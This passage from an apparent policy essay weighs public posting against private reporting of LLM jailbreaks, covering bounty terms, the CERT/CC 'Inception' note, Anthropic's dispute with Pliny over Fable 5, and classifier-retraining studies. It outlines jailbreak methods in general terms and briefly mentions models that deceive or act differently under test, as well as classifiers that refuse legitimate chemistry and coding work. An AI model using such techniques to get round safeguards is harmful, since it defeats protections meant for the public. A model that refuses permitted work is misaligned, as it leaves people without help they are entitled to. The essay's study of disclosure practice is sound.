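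The claim also holds better for the answers on display than for the prompt that produced them. Pliny likes to test a jailbreak by asking for a methamphetamine recipe, because the answer is easy to verify. Anyone who can verify the recipe already knows roughly what it should contain, so a screenshot of it adds little to what is available elsewhere. But someone who has the prompt can ask the model a different question, whose answer may be much harder to find.

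*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) gives some support to the jailbreakers' view. It compares real jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations and finds that the attempts were no more complex, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users seemed "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while models' safeguards improved. If so, a typical post may contain little that other people couldn't have come up with. But a simple prompt can be hard to think of and can still work, so low complexity is only indirect evidence of low danger.

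The same paper is much less favourable to posting unusual jailbreaks immediately. It warns that a truly new and complex attack could spread quickly and upset the present balance, so publishing one is riskier. It suggests that such attacks may come only from academic research. If so, academics would have more reason than hobbyists to delay publication, though a hobbyist who found such an attack would have the same reason.

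Another version of the argument is that secrecy is pointless because nobody can fix the flaw. Latent Space sums up Pliny and John V's view of guardrails as "security theater" that punishes capability without making anyone safer. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, makes a more specific argument about Claude Fable 5 in a piece that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. Researchers had asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with planted flaws, for security issues. Moussouris says that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

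Moussouris was defending a useful capability, not the practice of posting jailbreaks, but her argument is a good test of the claim that some flaws have no fix. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the reported technique almost entirely, so a fix existed, but it made the product worse for programmers, much as Moussouris had predicted.

Publishing a jailbreak prompt can do harm even when the flaw has no fix, because attackers can use the prompt for as long as the model is in service. Schneier gives a similar reason for opposing the publication of flaws in air traffic control. A permanent flaw does strengthen the case for warning people that it exists, because they can then avoid relying on the safeguard.

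### Shared learning and access for researchers

Pliny told VentureBeat that the BASI server exists partly to teach people about jailbreaking and to advance red teaming. Interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest that this kind of sharing works. People picked up ideas from one another's prompts and were careful to give credit, and one interviewee compared the process to improv. Even members of companies' professional red teams relied on Twitter to build their collections of techniques.

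Perhaps the best reason to release a working prompt is that other people can learn from it. They can run it, change it, and find out why it works, which they can't do with a screenshot. But posting a prompt also attracts new jailbreakers, whatever their motives. A critic complained to one interviewee that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into "a new passion". The interviewee was the only participant who described getting negative feedback, and it had happened once. People who shared openly in early 2023 evidently faced little social pressure to hold back.

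Pliny would welcome the recruits, on the grounds that sharing the work makes it easier. But much of the learning could happen without immediate public release. A vetted group such as BT6 could study a prompt while the developer worked on a fix, and newcomers could read about it afterwards. They would lose the chance to experiment while the jailbreak still worked on the newest model, which may be what many of them enjoy most.

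Some people also need jailbreaks because safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Pliny told TWiT about someone who, as Pliny recalled, was a chemistry professor at a large university and ran a nonprofit developing AI agents for chemistry research. A classifier had become so sensitive that the professor could no longer use Claude, so Pliny jailbroke the model and got the information. Pliny also says that even well-known researchers find it very hard to get models without guardrails.

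The story rests on Pliny's word, and Pliny sounded unsure of the details. An attacker could easily claim to be a chemist, so a developer would want better evidence than a message on X before lifting any restrictions. Pliny helped one person without publishing the prompt, so the case didn't require publication. It mainly supports having developers check researchers' credentials and give them the access they need. Until developers do this reliably, some researchers will keep using public jailbreaks, and they will have a reasonable complaint if a developer bans them for it.

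Even Pliny, the best-known advocate of open release, sometimes reports privately. Pliny told TWiT that they had made "plenty of responsible disclosures" and had sometimes worked for AI developers, though they described themselves as serving "the people first". But according to Latent Space, Pliny sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic during a dispute that included a demand for open data.

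## Reporting a jailbreak privately: the terms and the results

Pliny has reported some jailbreaks privately but chose not to take part in at least one bounty program, so the terms evidently matter. A hobbyist who wants to report a jailbreak has to find someone to tell, check that the company wants that kind of report, accept its secrecy rules and prove the finding. The company then decides whether to pay and whether to tell the hobbyist about any fix.

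### Finding someone who wants the report

It isn't always obvious which company to tell about a jailbreak. The security researcher David Kuszmar wrote about his own in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). The opening lines, reproduced in AInauten News (2026), describe how he and a colleague got the talking Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite to explain how to count cards at blackjack and how to make napalm. Epic Games, which runs Fortnite, said when it introduced the character in May 2025 that Google's Gemini model wrote the replies and ElevenLabs supplied the voice. A player could report the napalm answer to Epic or to Google, and each could reasonably think that the other should fix it.

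A company with a reporting channel may also not want reports of jailbreaks. The bug bounty OpenAI opened in April 2023 excluded problems with what the model writes, including jailbreaks, unless they also affected the security of one of its services. Microsoft's bounty for its AI assistant excluded prompt attacks whose results only the attacker sees. In October 2025, Google set up a separate bounty for AI products that offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for the most serious flaws, such as an attack that makes an assistant act against its own user. Google excluded jailbreaks from this bounty and asked people to report them through the product's feedback button, which records the model version and the conversation.

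These exclusions are sensible because software bounties mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker harm somebody else's account or data, while a jailbreaker usually gets a forbidden answer in their own chat window. A company that paid for every such answer would soon be paying repeatedly for rewordings of the same trick. But a feedback button is a poor substitute for a bounty. The reporter gets no case number, no contact and no date for a fix, so they can't tell whether the company is working on the problem or has ignored it.

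In March 2026, OpenAI began accepting some of these reports through a second bounty, for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. It still excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, so many of the screenshots people post on launch day would not qualify for payment.

### What the jailbreak bounties ask for

Developers pay for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons with a single prompt, in a fresh chat and without setting off its moderation system. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. Applicants whom OpenAI accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their correspondence with the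 company. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak through an invitation-only programme on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies.

Few people can meet these standards. In an earlier Anthropic test, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to more than five. This is a good result for the safeguards, but a hobbyist might reasonably prefer posting to an audience on X over doing 16 hours of unpaid work. The odds were a little better in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, in which four participants shared $55,000.

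Secrecy terms also vary a good deal. Under its ordinary security bounty, OpenAI asks reporters to keep a flaw confidential until it authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. This is close to the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, although OpenAI ultimately decides when reporters can publish. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5 bounty gave no date after which participants could publish.

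Few findings warrant long secrecy more than a prompt that unlocks help with biological weapons, but it is harder to see why the agreement should cover all of a participant's findings. A participant who got answers to seven of the ten questions could not warn the public, even without revealing the prompt, and might not be paid. OpenAI could keep the prompts secret and still let participants publish the number of questions answered, the model version and the date.

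### Anthropic's programme for Fable 5

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when it restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. To help people judge what counts as a jailbreak, it published a list of the requests that the model's classifiers should and should not block. They should always block requests to write ransomware or steal data, for example. For now they should also block "high-risk dual use" requests, such as developing an exploit, which security professionals make in their ordinary work but attackers also make. They should allow requests to debug code or fix known flaws.

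Requests to find new flaws in software are harder to classify. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is much less concerned about the rest. Someone who gets the model to find a bug can't tell from the answer alone whether they have a serious jailbreak. They would have to give the same code to other models, and probably test their technique on more than one kind of bug, since Anthropic's draft severity scale gives little weight to a technique that works only once. They also need to know enough about security to tell a real bug from an invented one. A professional can do this in a few days, but many people who post on Reddit and Discord could not.

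The programme doesn't cover some popular kinds of jailbreaking. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself, so one of Pliny's complaints doesn't apply to Anthropic. The cybersecurity classifiers also don't cover scams or cheating in games, though other classifiers may.

In its announcement, Anthropic invites reports from security researchers but doesn't mention payment, the length of any embargo, a right to publish or a safe harbour (a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith). The lack of a safe harbour matters because Anthropic lists "red teaming" and "bug bounties" among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. It says it will block them until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Until then, a hobbyist testing the classifiers will look much like an attacker to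 the company's monitoring systems.

### The gpt-oss challenge

OpenAI's $500,000 challenge for gpt-oss had far more generous terms. Anyone could enter through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and submit up to five previously undisclosed flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories would assess the entries. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a dataset based on the findings that held up, so the usual objection that participants sign away their results hardly applied.

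Pliny posted on X anyway. Dataconomy speculated about Pliny's eligibility but did not report any decision by OpenAI. Flaws had to be previously undisclosed, which would presumably have ruled out the jailbreak Pliny had just posted, but not anything else Pliny found.

The jailbreak might not have won much in any case. OpenAI was mainly looking for less familiar problems, such as models that deceive their users, sabotage a task, or behave differently when they seem to be under test. A prompt that produces forbidden recipes was already a familiar kind of finding, but it could attract plenty of attention on X.

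The case provides little evidence about whether immediate posting is harmful, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model and an embargo would not have protected anyone for long. It does suggest that a large prize and a promise of publication are not enough to attract everyone.

### "Inception" and the seven developers

A reporter whose jailbreak works on many companies' models can ask a coordinator to contact all of those companies. Kuszmar and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, did this in early 2025 through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which then published the note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) as VU#667211.

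Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he named "Inception", sets up one fictional scenario inside another. It worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's models. Liddle's jailbreak starts by asking a model how it should not answer, and it worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected model, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails or malware.

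CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. It described both methods in general terms and left out the prompts. The note records when CERT/CC told each company and how the company answered:

| Developer | Date notified | Notice before publication | Answer printed in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | An ordinary jailbreak, not an architectural flaw |
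| Google | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 days | None |

Microsoft is missing from this list, although its Copilot was also affected. Five of the companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's standard 45 days, but X had less than half of that.

DeepSeek did not deny that the reported jailbreak worked, but it disputed that this was the kind of flaw the report had alleged. The reporter had apparently believed that the model was revealing its system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a leak. It thanked the reporter and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though the note's own description includes DeepSeek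 among the affected services.

The note is also unclear about which vendors fixed the problem. Its solutions section says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the note prints only DeepSeek's statement and lists the status of the other six as "Unknown". Some of them may have fixed the problem and told CERT/CC informally. A member of the public could not tell from the note whether a particular chatbot was still vulnerable.

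The coordinator reached seven companies on three continents and set a publication date, which a hobbyist would struggle to do alone, but it could not make the companies answer.

### A report marked "resolved"

In his IEEE Spectrum article of 14 July 2026, Kuszmar described several systemic flaws that affected nearly all the major models, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, he had found seven ways of jailbreaking models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported these two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

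A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, he tried Inception on Claude again. He says exactly the same prompts worked, that even the most basic blacklist would have caught them, and that the company had not answered his messages.

The evidence that the jailbreak still works is weak, because it comes from a second-hand report of what Kuszmar said. iGuRu.gr links to the July article as its source, but that article came out four months before the listing, so it can't be the original source for the November test. It also isn't clear which Claude model Kuszmar tested or how often the prompts succeeded.

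Even if he is right, Anthropic may have been truthful when it marked the reports "resolved". The word can mean that staff finished dealing with a report, that the company blocked the jailbreak on the models it was then offering, or that it fixed the underlying weakness. Anthropic released several new models between April 2025 and November 2026, and an old jailbreak can start working again on a new model if nobody checks. Not checking would still be a serious failing, because rerunning a known prompt before each release takes almost no effort. A reporter who is told only "resolved" can't tell which meaning applies, and Kuszmar seems to have found out by trying the prompts himself.

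ClawdBytes' *Cross Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) summarises a similar complaint from another reporter, Malinor, who reported what they considered a critical flaw in February 2026. Malinor tried four of Anthropic's channels in the first week and got one reply, which treated the finding as a suggestion. Claude Opus 4.7 came out 58 days after the first report, and Malinor says it still had the flaw. They reported it again three days later and heard nothing. They also contacted eight American regulatory and oversight bodies and submitted two reports through HackerOne, both of which were dismissed.

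Malinor went public after 94 days, slightly longer than Project Zero's usual deadline. Malinor's own account, *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, comes with the emails and the HackerOne dismissals, but only regulators and Anthropic can ask to verify the technical findings. This restriction is responsible if the flaw is real, but it means that others can check only that Malinor got little response, not whether the report deserved a better one. Bounty reviewers see many mistaken reports, and this may have been one of them.

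Malinor complains that Anthropic never restricted the account they used, even though they repeatedly generated prohibited content with it. Malinor offers this as evidence of poor monitoring, but it also means that at least one person tested Claude for months without a ban, which counts against the common fear that testing will get an account banned.

Two complaints can't show how often Anthropic ignores reports, since people whose reports go well have less reason to write about them. Anthropic acted quickly on Amazon's report about Fable 5, but that report concerned a more capable model and came from a large company. Either the severity of the flaw or the identity of the reporter could explain the faster response, though hobbyists will probably suspect it was the reporter's identity.

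### Proposals for a better route

Researchers had proposed remedies for most of these problems by early 2025. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risks to testers. Developers' terms of service forbid much of what testers have to do, and developers enforce them by suspending accounts, often without a useful explanation or appeal. The paper proposes a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour, in which it promises not to close their accounts for that research.

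To keep attackers from posing as researchers to claim the safe harbour, the paper proposes either that a university, nonprofit or other body outside the developer vet researchers in advance, or that suspended users get a fair appeal. Vetting would suit academics better than anonymous hobbyists. An appeal would suit both, but users would have to show that they had followed the disclosure rules, so a jailbreaker who immediately posted a working prompt would probably lose. A safe harbour thus gives people a reason to report privately without protecting every kind of publication.

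More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It is less clear whether the extension protects a hobbyist with no academic post whose jailbreak falls outside the bounty's scope.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form in which the reporter identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports of a much wider range of flaws than security bounties cover, and would offer a safe harbour to those who report them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected.

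The standard form would help hobbyists most, because it would list the evidence to collect before they lose the conversation or the model changes. VU#667211 suggests that the coordination centre would help but would not be enough. CERT/CC had already filled that role, and six of the seven companies it notified gave it no statement to publish. For a centre to work, developers would at least have to agree to say whether they had reproduced a flaw and which models they had fixed.

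Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) come closer to this in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They propose that developers extend their model cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, so that reporters could compare a model's behaviour with what its developer had promised. The programme's scope could grow as people reported unexpected problems. Automated checks would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes between reporters and developers. Kuszmar could have taken his disagreement over the word "resolved" to such a panel, and Malinor could have asked it to review the dismissed reports without making the flaw public.

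The hacker convention DEF CON hosted a trial of these ideas in August 2024, using OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part, and the institute paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. Members of OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, so the trial was a limited test of independent judgement. The institute also already publishes its models and data, and has less to lose from an unfavourable ruling than commercial developers do.

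Progress since then has mostly concerned legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety testing, partly because the obstacles researchers described were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators of their most capable models who meet certain conditions, though this commitment was intended for selected evaluators rather than everyone with a chatbot account. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to waive the terms of service that would forbid it.

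## What developers do when a working jailbreak is posted

When somebody posts a jailbreak instead of reporting it, the developer has to find the post, check that the jailbreak works and judge how serious it is. The developer can then retrain a classifier, change the model, restrict accounts, dispute the claim in public or do nothing. Anthropic has described its process in some detail, though other developers may work differently.

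### Finding the post and reproducing the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes several ways of finding jailbreaks. Outside firms search public forums and black markets on Anthropic's behalf, mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also analyses past conversations with monitoring systems that perform better than its live classifiers because they don't have to work instantly. These systems can't stop an answer in progress, and privacy and data-retention rules limit what they cover, but they can catch a jailbreak that its finder never posted. The company's bounty also encourages invited testers to report jailbreaks that are already public.

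In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. This should help people who report privately more than it speeds up the response to a post on X.

How easily staff can reproduce a jailbreak depends on what the post includes. If it includes the full prompt, they can test it immediately, but they need to run it many times because a model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. If it includes only a screenshot, they have to find the conversation in the company's records or work out the method themselves. They also need to check which model produced the answer. Fable 5 passes requests in sensitive areas to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer in a Fable 5 chat may have come from Opus 4.8.

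A developer can automate part of this. Piet, Chow and colleagues built a system that starts from conversations in which a model gave a harmful answer (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it was used to ask. The system then attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the combined prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the text as a universal jailbreak.

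This method, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. That false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking, and the researchers suggest using the method to flag possible new threats for human analysts. They ran the trials on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that sometimes answered harmful questions without any jailbreak. A developer would need to repeat the trials on its own model before concluding that its safeguards had failed.

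### Judging whether it matters

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A publicly posted jailbreak gets the full score on the last factor. But if it gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, Anthropic classes it as informational without scoring the other factors, however many people have seen it.

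Developers may not be alarmed by a jailbreak screenshot that alarms other people. Anthropic designed its biological-weapons safeguards around attackers who need repeated help over a long period. It did not intend them to block every commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they often block such facts. Some jailbreaks also make the model much less capable, so an attacker gains little from them.

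Staff still can't ignore a post just because the answer it shows is harmless. They first have to try the prompt on worse questions.

### Retraining a classifier

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending partly on the threat. The classifier it built in response to Amazon's separate report on Fable 5 was consistent with that estimate: Anthropic announced it 18 days after the government intervened. A jailbreak posted by a hobbyist, with no government involved, may well take longer to fix.

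*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), written partly by Anthropic researchers, tested how much a developer can learn from a handful of examples of a jailbreak. The researchers noted that people had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers spend less effort on building a perfect defence and more on quickly repairing an imperfect one.

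The researchers used six kinds of attack, including encoded requests, long runs of fake examples and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened the user's input. They gave each defence a few successful examples of every attack. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per attack to write imitations aimed at other harmful requests, which the researchers call "jailbreak proliferation".

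They compared five ways of using this material:

- retraining the input classifier on it
- writing text-matching rules that filter out similar prompts
- training a simpler classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- showing the existing classifier the known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- adding protective text to the user's prompt before the model reads it

Retraining the input classifier worked best. After one example of each attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%. For variants the classifier had not been trained on, such as requests disguised with a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. Text-matching rules also worked well against attacks of the same kind but much less well against variants. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both sets of tests got past the retrained classifier, compared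 with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless questions, though retraining the classifier added very few refusals. That result probably understates the increase somewhat, because the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to preserve the original refusal rate and trained it on harmless questions from the same collection they used to test it. Anthropic had more trouble avoiding the trade-off in a real product, where its new Fable 5 classifier blocked more routine coding requests. Even before that change, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the model's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model.

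Exemptions can reduce this burden for some customers. Anthropic lets organisations it has vetted bypass certain classifiers but still monitors their use. Hobbyists and programmers with ordinary accounts do not get these exemptions.

Peng and colleagues also explain when a quick repair isn't enough. Quick repairs work well if an attacker needs a long series of answers to do harm, because the developer may fix the jailbreak before the attacker has them all. If one answer can do serious damage, a fix that arrives a week after the post may come too late. The approach also relies on the developer noticing the jailbreak before attackers use it, and a public post helps both find it.

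### How long a retrained classifier stays useful

Jailbreakers keep changing their methods, so a classifier also needs regular maintenance. Piet and colleagues measured this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, whose vote counts roughly showed which ones were popular on a given day. Others came from a collection by Shen and colleagues, which Piet's team had to relabel. They kept about 900 of its 2,674 prompts because many of the rest weren't reusable jailbreaks.

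A classifier trained only on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then retrained it every week, using its own verdicts on the previous week's prompts instead of human labels. The classifier could have learned from its own mistakes, but jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up. Over the whole period, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, which was as good as retraining it with correct labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% at the same false alarm rate.

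Small differences in a classifier's false-alarm rate matter because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. On a service that receives ten million harmless prompts a day, a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would block 10,000 of them, and one with a 1% rate would block 100,000. Developers therefore can't simply make a classifier stricter whenever someone posts a new jailbreak.

The weekly classifier did badly against unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers tested it on two automated methods absent from the training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Active monitoring, which detects jailbreaks by what they do rather than how they are worded, caught 51% and 79%.

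Even the good results probably overstate the classifier's performance. About 3,000 of the jailbreak samples came from 76 JailbreakChat prompts, which the researchers paired with different harmful questions, so the classifier processed the same texts repeatedly. The team also assumed that attackers knew nothing about the classifier and did not adapt to it. The study is decent evidence that a developer can use public posts to stop people copying popular jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that this works against a new kind of attack posted on launch day, when the developer has nothing similar to train on.

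### Blocking a wording and removing a weakness

The quickest fix is to block the exact text of a posted prompt, but this only stops people who copy it unchanged. A jailbreak usually exploits something general about the model, such as its tendency to play a character or to follow instructions in coded text, and many other wordings can exploit the same thing. To remove the weakness, the developer has to get the model or its classifiers to recognise a harmful request in any of these wordings, without stopping the model from writing fiction or decoding text for everyone else.

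Attackers can also develop a weakness that has been only partly fixed into something worse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, that refined a fairly ineffective jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Most hobbyists don't have the institutes' resources, but developers still can't assume that a weak jailbreak will stay that way.

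Changing the model itself is a more fundamental response than adding a filter, but it takes longer. Piet and colleagues say that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. The slow fixes that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023 are consistent with this.

Pliny claimed in 2024 that none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. VentureBeat published the claim and, in the same article, reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both statements can be true if OpenAI blocked the original text and Pliny got a slightly altered version to work. Shen and colleagues similarly found that typing errors made an old prompt more effective again.

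The claim also depends heavily on the word "fully", since a jailbreak that needs twenty attempts is much less useful than one that works at once. If a developer blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer blocks 99%, the chance falls to 18%. The jailbreak isn't fully patched in either case, but it is slower to use and easier for the developer's monitoring systems to detect.

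Pliny's claim was thus plausible for 2024, though Pliny gave no success rates to support it. It is a poor guide to models with strong classifiers. In the same interview, Pliny said that systems that delete the whole conversation when a content filter is triggered were among the hardest to jailbreak. Developers have since greatly improved these filters, and testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newest classifiers.

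### Restricting accounts

A developer can warn or ban the person who posted a jailbreak much faster than it can retrain a model. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that no developer had banned them, though they had received a "fair share of warnings". Pliny thought most companies understood that public jailbreaking did part of their job for them. OpenAI banned Pliny's account in 2025 but then reinstated it.

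Banning the poster does little about a prompt that is already public, because everyone else can still use it. The poster may also open another account, or become less willing to report the next jailbreak privately. A ban makes more sense against someone who uses the jailbreak to do harm, particularly if they need many attempts and leave a clear trail. But that person is hard to tell apart from a tester, who may leave much the same trail.

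### Disputing the claim: Pliny and Fable 5

Sometimes the developer denies that a post shows a jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and shortly afterward Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used prompting methods involving several AI agents, and to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

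An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals doesn't switch them off. The company also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already public. It had reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

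Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Refusal training is a safeguard, so a person who gets past it has jailbroken the model in the ordinary sense, even if the classifiers still work. Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrower definition, under which a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a recurring disagreement, in which developers count only complete and reliable bypasses as jailbreaks, while researchers count any output the model was supposed to withhold.

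On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor", meaning that they unblocked requests unlikely to do harm. These would not have counted as jailbreaks under the narrower definition Anthropic's spokesperson had given SecurityWeek. The company didn't say whether they included Pliny's.

The rest of the dispute is factual, and outsiders could check little of it. They could judge from the screenshots whether the information was already public, but only Anthropic could search its records to see which model produced each answer. If Fable 5 had routed some of Pliny's requests to Opus 4.8, that would explain the outputs from another model without any fakery, but Anthropic did not publicly give this explanation.

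Outsiders also had very little time to try the jailbreak. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June, three days after launch, because of the government order that followed Amazon's report. Daily Security Review found no independent verification of either side's position. Anthropic later reported that the US government's testing institute had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is relevant, but it comes through Anthropic and concerns the safeguards in general, not Pliny's examples.

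Pliny probably got past the model's refusals but not its classifiers. Anthropic more or less conceded the first point, and none of Pliny's reported examples establishes that the classifiers failed. Anthropic could have made its case much stronger, without helping attackers, by listing which model each screenshot came from.

Disputing a claim is fast and takes almost no engineering time, but people who see the claim may never see the reply. On 23 June, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, reported that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" but didn't mention Anthropic's denial. Commenters took the post to be about Pliny, and one argued that the jailbreak meant little because the vast majority of users couldn't repeat it. That is a fair point about a method that takes several agents and long experience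 to run, but it wouldn't apply to a prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window.

### Doing nothing

Developers may also decide that a jailbreak isn't worth fixing. In *Jailbreaking*, an undated article for the security company Blue41, Van hamme writes, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" Like Pliny, Van hamme expects serious attackers to prefer models they can download and alter. Van hamme adds that these attackers have to remove the refusals only once, whereas those who rely on prompts have to keep up with each new defence. Van hamme also thinks that most jailbreaks reveal little that people couldn't find elsewhere.

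The argument is strongest for mild jailbreaks of models that attackers could easily replace. A developer that retrained its classifiers after every jailbreak that produced a rude poem would annoy many customers and protect hardly anyone. But Van hamme also says the situation is temporary, because jailbreaks become more dangerous as models become more capable and gain control over things like payments and email. The comparison with freely available tools was already much less reassuring for the leading models of 2026, because they can find software flaws that those tools miss.

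Developers that ignore a mild jailbreak may also miss an early warning. Peng and colleagues point out that people may try a technique on something trivial, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone uses it for a more dangerous request. A developer that checks what else the technique can do has a chance to fix the weakness before that happens, and it doesn't need to block the swearing to do so.

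Developers also have commercial reasons to respond. Daily Security Review argues that companies in regulated industries weigh safety claims heavily when choosing a model, and that they will consider a disputed jailbreak whether or not the claim is true. It gives no example of a lost sale, so this is a plausible argument rather than a finding. It also notes that AI has no established equivalent of the public catalogue of software flaws, so buyers must follow such disputes through the press.

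Jailbreaks can also lead regulators to act. The clearest case is the order that took Fable 5 offline, which the government issued after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, not because of Pliny's post. A developer that cares about regulation therefore can't neglect privately reported jailbreaks in favor of the ones that get attention on X.

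## Whether public posting has caused measurable harm

Nobody has measured how much harm publicly posted jailbreaks do, though how urgently a developer should respond to one depends on that harm. People have used openly shared bypasses to do harm, most clearly by making sexual images of real women. No public report appears to connect a hobbyist's launch-day post to a serious cyberattack or a weapon. That is mildly reassuring, but few people outside the developers can check whether such a connection exists.

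### The difference that posting makes

The harm at issue is a difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens:

added harm = harm after a public post − harm after a private report of the same jailbreak

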